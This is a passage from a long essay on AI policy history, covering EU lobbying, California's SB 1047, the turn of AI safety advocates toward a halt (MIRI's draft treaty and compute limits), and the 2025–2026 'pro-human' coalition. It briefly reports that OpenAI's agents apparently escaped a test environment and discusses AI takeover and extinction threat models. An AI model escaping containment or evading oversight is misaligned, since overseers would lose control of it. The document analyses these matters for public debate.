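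Fear of foreign competition is the other main explanation. American companies warned that regulation would hand the lead to China. Verfassungsblog describes the same argument in Europe and asks why the EU would want to compete with a surveillance system that its own law was supposed to prevent. But in the dispute over foundation models, the executives and ministers mostly feared falling behind the United States. The influence of money is hard to separate from this fear, because companies pay lobbyists to make officials worry about competition. The French government, though, wanted a national AI industry for its own reasons and might have resisted the rules even without much lobbying.

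Lobbying and competition explain the EU negotiations better than infighting does. The two groups agreed on most of the important points, and the rules nearly collapsed only when three governments sided with their national companies. SB 1047 is harder to judge because the critics' split, the companies' lobbying and the governor's worries about the economy all worked against the bill.

The fate of three state bills in 2024 suggests that companies could stop an ambitious AI bill whether or not its supporters had quarreled, though three bills are too few to prove it. These bills concerned only present harms, so AI safety groups had no reason to fight them, and they should have done well if infighting was the main obstacle. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, but a similar bill in Connecticut failed, apparently after a campaign by a technology trade association, according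 to Transformer. California's AB 2930 died in the legislature in August, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the state rejected each group's main bill in the same year.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking individual clauses through successive drafts. They could compare the drafts with dated position papers and meeting records to see whether a clause was weakened after a company objected or after one group of critics attacked the other's proposal. They could count how often AI ethics groups formally opposed an AI safety bill, how often safety groups formally opposed an ethics bill, and how often each stayed silent. They could also ask legislators and their staff whether the disagreement changed any votes or only gave legislators a reason for votes they would have cast anyway.

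Some of these records are hard to get. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Commission minutes and company papers through freedom of information requests, but the public can't use such requests to learn what lobbyists told individual members of the European Parliament. The final EU negotiations were closed to the public, but Microsoft apparently knew about the tiered proposal days before the press reported it.

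## Why did AI safety advocates come to favor a halt?

The laws of 2021 to 2024 regulated companies that build advanced AI but didn't stop any of them from building it. By 2023 part of the AI safety movement, which had dismissed Joy's proposal for two decades, wanted governments to stop companies from building advanced AI. These advocates had mostly lost hope of making superintelligence safe in time, and the public was more willing to listen than they had expected. They also thought governments could enforce a ban by tracking the specialized chips needed to train AI. Many other safety researchers still oppose a halt, some for reasons that date back to 2000.

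### An idea almost nobody discussed

Around 2012, someone on one of the movement's forums asked whether anybody had written seriously about relinquishment, and could name only McKibben's *Enough*. They later remembered Joy's essay but didn't think much of it. They suggested slowing whole sectors, such as computing and biotechnology, or even economic growth. Another participant replied that most governments were trying to end an economic slowdown, so it would take immense political power to make them want one.

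The few people who did propose a halt didn't always keep supporting it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Anthony Berglas, who wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but decided nobody could enforce this. They also cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. Goertzel and Pitt feared that by then there would be too little time to negotiate a treaty.

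Most of the movement was counting on solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In December 2020, MIRI conceded that its main research push of the previous three years had largely failed. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. He still saw no hope in stopping AI. In another essay that year, he wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI because "GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips companies use to train AI). If the leading developer held back, he expected five others to be able to destroy the world two years later.

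### Grace's case for slowing down

That December, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the option of slowing AI. She knew many of these people and thought they had a double standard. They had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of human beings.

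Grace argued that restraint is common. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering have all moved much more slowly than they could have. Most of her examples are delays or partial limits, so they don't refute Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has permanently given up a general technology. But she was only asking people to consider a delay, and she thought even a year or two could be valuable.

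In 2001 Yudkowsky had objected to Joy's use of the word "we". Grace objected to it for the opposite reason. She argued that when safety researchers said "we" couldn't slow AI down, they usually meant themselves or the United States, and overlooked everyone else who might. For example, if fear of China was the only thing stopping Americans from slowing down, China could propose that both countries do so.

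She also doubted that AI was really an arms race. She imagined two players who each decide whether to build a weapon at a cost of 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then added a 50 percent chance that any building at all destroys everything both players own. These are one player's average payoffs:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
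| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects the other to hold back. In an ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 45 percent. She acknowledged making up the numbers, and her loss of 10 units is far too small for extinction. If the loss is 100 units instead, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. But a player whose rival is already building still does better to join in unless the chance of disaster exceeds 90 percent, however bad extinction is, because in the model a second builder adds no danger. Fear of extinction can therefore keep two countries from starting a race, but it can't easily end one unless each can check that the other has stopped.

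### From an essay to a campaign

Yudkowsky refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and keep lowering the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the governments in it should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

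Some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes. He said he meant conventional attacks, even on a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Bostrom had imagined similar attacks over nanotechnology in 2002, but in a specialist paper. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to preemptive strikes.

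Yudkowsky didn't expect any government to adopt his plan, but others were more hopeful. That spring Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, founded PauseAI in Utrecht, and its members were soon protesting outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Volunteers who weren't AI researchers and didn't need a company's goodwill were now campaigning for a halt.

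In the same year, MIRI began to put public communication and policy ahead of research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it did so because its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments. One staff member publicly disagreed, arguing that the institute was better at research than at campaigning. By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced research.

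### The book and the draft treaty

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, and a ban on publishing research on more powerful AI techniques. The reviewer called these remedies draconian but understandable given what the two men believe. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than their earlier writing and thought it left some premises unexplained.

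People from both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the institute's staff wrote a treaty in reply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out fifteen articles, the first modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and these limits on training:

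- above 10^22 operations, governments monitor the run;
- above 10^23 operations, further training of an existing model is illegal;
- above 10^24 operations, all training is illegal.

The top limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required a report. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of R1.

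To make cheating difficult, the draft would ban anyone from keeping more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen running at half speed would need about four years to reach the illegal level.

Better training methods would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations in five years could match a run 243 times as large today, which would exceed Biden's reporting threshold. They therefore propose banning research on better methods too. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also propose interviewing researchers and protecting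 whistleblowers.

### Why the old objections lost their force

Yudkowsky's 2001 case for building a friendly AI quickly depended on the safety work being small. By 2023 he thought solving the safety problem could easily take thirty years. Slow progress counts heavily against the 2001 plan, though it doesn't prove that the problem is nearly impossible.

This changed his conclusion because his 2001 calculation had assumed that a failed ban would triple the risk of disaster. Once he thought disaster was almost certain anyway, a failed ban could hardly make things worse. If doing nothing carries a 95 percent risk and a failed ban 99 percent, a ban is worth trying even with a 5 percent chance of success. If those risks are 10 and 15 percent, the chance of success has to be better than one in three. People in AI safety who agree about politics can therefore still disagree about a halt.

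Faster progress in AI weakened Dertouzos's 2000 advice to wait for clear danger. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They want to halt development before that happens, because governments would otherwise have to control both how people use the model and how companies train the next one.

More had argued that billions of people would never agree to give up a promising technology. But after ChatGPT's release, people outside the field who heard that AI might cause extinction often replied that maybe nobody should build it, which gave Yudkowsky "a tiny flash of hope". ChatGPT was perhaps the Sputnik that Goertzel and Pitt had been waiting for. Public sympathy doesn't guarantee a treaty, though, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign one.

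The concentrated supply of chips addresses Yudkowsky's fear of a lone hacker, at least for now. Branwen had pointed to the chip factories a decade earlier. Since then, it had become clear that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which few people could have known in 2001. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan could fail if somebody finds a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips.

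### How close is this to Joy's proposal?

| | Joy in 2000 | Scher and colleagues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop? | Dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Large-scale training of general AI, and research that leads to superintelligence |
| For how long? | No end date | Until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades |
| Who checks? | Inspectors, with help from scientists who blow the whistle | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, which track chips and interview researchers |

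The new demand is narrower than Joy's and much more specific. It exempts self-driving cars and other specialized AI, whereas Joy never listed what he would stop. But the ban on research is relinquishment in Joy's original sense, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike having to ask for it.

The larger difference is what people hope will come after a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they apparently still want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could guide the world through the transition. McKibben wrote *Enough* to oppose that kind of genetic engineering. He and Yudkowsky could support the same halt but disagree completely about how to use the time.

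A transhumanist can support a halt meant to be temporary, but it could become permanent in practice. Scher and colleagues would lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and agreed on their methods, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. In a discussion of the draft under the title *New report*, one commenter who liked the idea of waiting for enhanced humans complained that the draft has no good exit plan and would slow safety research on the kind of AI that companies actually build.

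Scher and colleagues expect some people who don't fear an AI takeover to support a halt because it would also delay mass unemployment and the concentration of power. A reader commenting on Grace's essay, posted as *Let's think* (2022), had already seen the chance to ally with people who cared little about extinction. The reader thought this was probably a good idea, but worried that it's hard to be in an alliance without confusing your own beliefs with your allies'.

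### Safety researchers who oppose a halt

Many safety researchers would rather work inside AI companies. They argue that they learn most from the newest models and that it's better to have careful people involved in company decisions. Some also hope that AI will soon do much of the alignment research. The mathematician Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI in 2026 but still insisted on pressing ahead.

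Grace was skeptical of the argument about careful people, because it hardly matters who switches on a superintelligence that nobody can control. A careful company might still succeed where a careless one would fail, though, if control is difficult but possible. Scher and colleagues think AI might be able to do alignment research, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because an AI good enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous.

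Others fear that a pause would help the least careful developers. Grace reports that the blogger Scott Alexander worried that safety advocates would mainly slow down the companies that already listen to them, since those are the ones they influence most. This is a strong objection to a halt in one country. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so whoever broke the agreement or resumed first might make a sudden leap. The draft would let countries keep their AI chips, and its drafters acknowledge that this could leave little time to stop a country that broke the rules openly.

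Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, but he now argues for building it fairly soon. He compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure aging. More had made much the same case against Joy in 2000, and Bostrom has added the arithmetic. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

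(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but advocates of a temporary halt want to launch later. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait while safety improves. The trade-off is the same as in 2002, except that he now counts ordinary deaths against delay, and they are much more common than extinction. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If launching today carried a 20 percent risk, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to below about 18 percent. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. He often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, and he warns that a badly run pause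 could do more harm than good.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, a surprising choice for a founder of the study of existential risk. He stressed in a note to readers on a forum version of the paper that an overall answer would have to include other factors. Häggström thinks this caveat isn't enough, because policymakers may take the calculations as advice. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never asks whether people consent to the risk. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

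A halt also raises a problem of consent, since people dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't agreed to wait. But unlike extinction, a halt leaves later voters free to change their minds.

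## How did the coalition of 2025 and 2026 form?

A halt needs broad public support, and AI safety advocates couldn't supply much of it alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began seeking allies who could. It collected signatures for a ban on superintelligence and gathered campaigners in New Orleans to agree on a list of principles. Then it put Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist in President Trump's White House, on the same program in Washington. The partners agree that AI companies have too much power, and most of them also worry about children and jobs. The institute organized all of these efforts, but some of the principles look more like its partners' work than its own.

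### A thirty-word demand

The institute published its statement on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, this ban had no fixed end date, but it would have let companies keep improving more ordinary AI tools.

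*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement that the institute's website dates to the following March, names the best-known signers. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement two years earlier. Bannon was new, as were the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Two evangelical leaders also signed, as did an adviser to the pope on AI, Prince Harry, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, was probably the signer closest to the older relinquishment critics. The announcement features none of the AI ethics scholars who had attacked the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signers by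 that evening and tens of thousands by the end of the year.

The ban ends only if both conditions hold, so people with opposite hopes could sign without saying which outcome they wanted. A transhumanist who eventually wants superintelligence can expect researchers to solve the safety problem and the public to agree. Someone who shares McKibben's view of human life can expect the public never to agree, which would keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied.

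The signers didn't specify who would measure the consensus, how large a majority counts as buy-in, or how much computing power a developer could use in the meantime. MIRI's draft treaty sets exact limits on computing power, such as 10^24 operations, but few church leaders would have signed something so technical. The institute's allies also described the demand in conflicting ways. Max Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

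In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Tegmark went further and said 95 percent didn't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, though many of the people he counted may just want some rules. The 64 percent figure is fairer, and still a large majority.

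In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's message was entirely about extinction. The 2025 announcement lists lost jobs first, then threats to civil liberties, dignity and national security, and extinction last. That order suits the audience because the public ranks existential risk below both job losses and damage to human relationships, according to findings by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

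### The meeting in New Orleans

Supporters of the October statement only had to sign it, but the institute wanted its partners to help write the next text. It invited them to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. There were about 90 guests, according to an article from The Verge excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The organizers kept the guest list secret, and people learned who else was coming only when they walked into the room. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters, and progressives who had tried to draft Sanders for president.

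The conference page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists about a hundred people, including a dozen of the institute's own staff. MIRI sent its chief executive and its president, Nate Soares. Katja Grace, who had complained in 2022 that her colleagues wouldn't even discuss slowing AI down, also attended, as did the head of PauseAI US. The Foresight Institute, which had dealings with Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2000, sent a program director. All three organizations that sponsored California's SB 1047 took part. Others came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the union federation AFL-CIO, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and Bannon's show *War Room*.

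AI ethics was the least represented. Lawyers and analysts from digital rights groups attended, along with the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics, but nobody came from the AI Now Institute or from the organizations that Gebru and Buolamwini founded. Colin McGlynn advises the progressive campaign group Demand Progress on AI. According to his conference biography, the group believes that everyone worried about AI "is on the same side", whatever their reason, and that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety is "counterproductive for both sides".

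Richardson, who took part in the meeting, describes it in *Keep the Future Human*. She handles communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum, whose association endorsed the declaration, so she is sympathetic to it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, opened the meeting by accusing AI companies of a "race to replace". He said companies had stopped treating AI as a tool that helps people and were trying to build systems that do without them. He described the race to general AI as a race to replace human work, and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. The phrase was well chosen because it means layoffs to a union official, teenagers confiding in chatbots to a pastor, and machines that nobody can control to an AI safety researcher.

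Participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and privacy. They compared the big technology platforms to feudal manor houses and described chatbots that imitate intimacy as an early warning. Richardson records as a "core principle" of the discussion of wealth and power that technology is not inevitable, because societies choose how to deploy it. Kurzweil and Bostrom had thought roughly the opposite when they rejected Joy's proposal. Researchers from the field that Bostrom helped to found were now meeting with people who agreed with Joy on this point.

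### What the 33 principles ask for

The institute published the declaration on March 4. Hardin (2026) lists the declaration's five themes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, protection of human experience, individual freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. The table shows some of the 33 principles from the Future of Life Institute's text and the group whose concern each one mainly reflects.

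| Principle | What it would require | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | No development of superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | AI safety |
| No Reckless Architectures | No systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown", or control weapons of mass destruction | AI safety, and Joy in 2000 |
| Capability Honesty | Accurate claims by companies about what their systems can and can't do | AI ethics |
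| Failure Transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible | AI ethics |
| Data Rights and Privacy | A right to see, correct and delete personal data, including in training sets | Digital rights groups |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | Democratic support for AI's role in changing work and society | Labor |
| Defense of Family and Community Bonds | No replacement of family, friends or faith communities by AI | Faith groups and social conservatives |
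| No AI Personhood | No legal personhood for AI, and no systems designed to deserve it | Faith groups and defenders of human nature |

Some principles combine the concerns of different groups. Personal Liability, for example, addresses concerns of both grieving parents and AI safety researchers, since it would bring criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. Another principle warns against AI that would "severely limit humanity's future options", which is close to Bostrom's idea of losing humanity's potential but leaves out his interest in posthumans.

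The declaration calls for testing before release, company liability, and a ban on superintelligence, three demands that people can support for very different reasons. Companies would have to test chatbots, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. The declaration doesn't call for limits on data centers, perhaps because unions whose members build them might have objected.

A bigger omission is discrimination. None of the 33 principles mentions racial or sexual bias, predictive policing, or the badly paid contractors who label training data, although AI ethics scholars built much of their field on these subjects. At least one person in New Orleans must have known about them, since the ACLU sent the person who oversees its work on algorithms. Conservative partners would probably have refused language about racial bias. Leaving it out broadened the coalition on the right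 but gave AI ethics scholars less reason to join.

### A "transhumanist project"

The preamble warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". In the March release, Hardin quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The Future of Life Institute was now publishing, in its own press release, much the same case against transhumanism that McKibben or Fukuyama could have made in 2003.

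This is a remarkable change for an AI safety organization, given the field's origins. Some AI safety advocates still hope for a posthuman future. Soares, who was in New Orleans, has looked to genetically engineered geniuses for help, which would count as altering humanity. The wording leaves some room for people with such views, because signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the line about the fringe is in the preamble, which the institute wrote.

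The alliance between transhumanists and social conservatives is partly one of convenience. But a person can oppose replacing humanity without opposing every enhancement, and someone who wants people to live for a thousand years has an obvious reason to stop a machine that might kill them first. The two groups can work together until they have to decide how to use the time a ban would give them.

### Who wrote the declaration, and who only signed it?

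According to the March release, the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops, then gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. Richardson describes a process the institute controlled more closely, in which Aguirre set the theme and asked participants to identify principles, and the organizers introduced a final text at the end. Both accounts can be true if the institute drafted the text from what people had said at the workshops. Still, guests who didn't know who else was coming couldn't have agreed on amendments beforehand. The published agenda begins with a 3 p.m. check-in and an evening reception, which left about two days to discuss 33 principles.

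Several famous endorsers of the declaration apparently didn't attend the conference. The conference page doesn't list Bannon, Bengio, Russell, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader or Meredith Whittaker. Whittaker matters most for the old quarrel because she co-founded the AI Now Institute. The page also omits two unions that endorsed the declaration, SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. These endorsers may have contributed at earlier workshops or in writing, but the available accounts show only that they signed.

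About forty organizations display their logos on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law, Public Citizen and PauseAI. The ACLU, the Heritage Foundation and MIRI sent people to the New Orleans conference, but their logos aren't on the site.

The content is better evidence that partners influenced the text. An AI safety organization working alone probably wouldn't have written a principle about faith communities, or one requiring AI that does the work of a doctor or lawyer to meet the same duties to clients. The 2023 pause letter had nothing similar. The October demand reappears almost word for word, as one of 33 principles. The institute seems to have controlled the guest list and the framing, while its partners added many of the details.

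The public had no part in drafting the principles, but the Future of Life Institute polled voters on them afterwards. Its *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, more than three weeks after the conference. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83 percent. Respondents had to choose between opposing statements, and few people seem likely to prefer the opposite of that one. A poll like this can show that the principles sound attractive but doesn't measure what voters would give up for them.

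### The Pro-Human Assembly

By September 2026 the coalition had new evidence for its warnings. Jacobin reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it saw itself as the only responsible AI laboratory. He saw Anthropic's belief as part of the danger.

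NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for a slowdown the weekend before the Assembly. President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported some guardrails but argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

Several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, an all-day event that the Future of Life Institute organized to persuade Congress to act faster. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) describes the program, which included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Coxon, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It also included San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the actors Ashley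 Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

The coalition's members didn't all want the same policy. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Bannon wanted executive action because he thought Congress would take too long to pass a law, and he also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips. A chip embargo would antagonize China, whose cooperation a treaty needs, although a negotiator might offer to lift the embargo in return for a treaty.

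Other speakers had more immediate aims. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Curi that parents wouldn't accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to "make safety as important as innovation". She cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. So one of the coalition's largest unions was bargaining with an AI company while campaigning for laws to restrain the industry. That is normal for a union, but much more moderate than Yudkowsky's demand to shut everything down.

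The 2002 alliance against human cloning had also joined left and right, but around a single demand. The Assembly's speakers could share a program without backing one another's demands. That makes the coalition easier to hold together, but harder to use to pressure legislators, who can try to satisfy it by choosing the easiest of 33 principles.

### What holds the partners together?

The coalition's strongest bond is a common opponent, the AI companies. The argument for this appears in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, the forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its author managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the Guardrails Alliance, a political group that supports AI regulation. The post argues that AI safety is "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". Any rule that does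 much to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it. Safety advocates shouldn't expect help even from Anthropic, which has had shareholders to satisfy since it went public. Rules against other harms, such as AI that denies people health benefits or chatbots in schools, would cost the same companies money. Labor and the populist left have experience with such fights, so the post recommends that AI safety advocates learn from them.

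Early AI safety advocates blamed almost no one. But according to the post, the movement should accept that companies are responsible for what they build, as AI ethics scholars had been telling it since at least 2023.

The argument is convincing about who will resist regulation, but weaker about what to demand. Removing chatbots from schools would cost companies money without making superintelligence any less likely. Companies also sometimes favor expensive rules if their rivals would have to pay more. This may help explain why company leaders asked for a slowdown in September, though they may also have been frightened. Bannon gave them no credit for this, telling Curi that the "Oligarchs" were "finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning".

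Concern for children's safety unites people who disagree about how intelligent AI is. A chatbot can deepen a lonely teenager's despair whether it understands the conversation or only predicts the next word, so Bender and Yudkowsky could both want it off the market without changing their beliefs. The issue also brought in parents who had already fought technology companies. Joann Bogard, who was in New Orleans, lost her 15-year-old son to a "choking challenge" that spread on social media in 2019. Conservatives who usually oppose business regulation can defend child safety rules as protection for families.

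Jobs are a more awkward shared concern. Sanders told the Assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of them, which assumes that AI will be good enough to do the work. A union official who thinks AI is overrated might instead fear that managers will replace people with something worse. Both can support the declaration's call for democratic control over changes to work, but they might want different laws. Sanders would worry about how to support people without jobs, while the union official might want a rule requiring a human to make certain decisions.

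Concentrated power is the oldest of the shared concerns. People in New Orleans asked nearly the same questions about AI that the ETC Group had asked about nanotechnology in 2003. But the left and right fear somewhat different powers. Toscano objected to the federal government as well as Silicon Valley. The declaration addresses his complaint by ruling out major changes imposed by "unilateral corporate or government decree". Safety advocates who want a strong regulator, or inspectors with access to every large computing site, may find that some of their partners distrust these authorities as well as the companies.

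### Who pays, and who brings the voters?

The Future of Life Institute is the coalition's main convener and one of its main funders. Early in 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute is also the largest single funder of PauseAI, so two of the organizations that endorsed the declaration are less independent of each other than their separate endorsements suggest. The unions and churches have their own members and income, and could leave the coalition without losing either.

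The Guardrails Alliance has broader funding. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Constantin reported in *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) that technology workers, unions and parents had given it about $5 million and that it hoped to raise $15 million. Its main adversary, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from donors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

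AI safety groups can't make up the difference in votes. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls their concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes the analyst Anton Leicht as saying that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. The Future of Life Institute can pay for a conference and choose whom to invite, but it can't deliver the votes of teachers or churchgoers. If Congress offers protections for children and workers without a ban on superintelligence, the coalition's membership groups may well accept.

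Safety advocates still had reasons to want a wider movement. After an attack on Sam Altman in the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. One attack is little evidence for this, but people who are frightened of AI do need a useful way to act on that fear.

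Safety advocates disagree about how openly to work with political parties. Some worry that funding partisan groups will turn the other side against regulation. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that this risk matters less for a popular cause, and that funders should support groups on both the left and the right. Its main example is Trump, who retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. A few such cases can't settle the question, since popular causes do sometimes become partisan, but funding both sides at least reduces the risk.

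Another dispute is over who should lead. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism is too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Effective altruists supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, so this would put the field's newer allies in charge of some of its oldest supporters.

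## Who stays outside the coalition, and why?

Many who refuse to join the coalition also want governments to restrain AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think talk of extinction serves the companies' interests, and some socialists won't share a stage with Steve Bannon. Construction unions want the jobs building data centers. Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but want different remedies or allies. Critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. They pressed this charge harder in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown themselves. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false.

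### Gebru, Bender and Hanna

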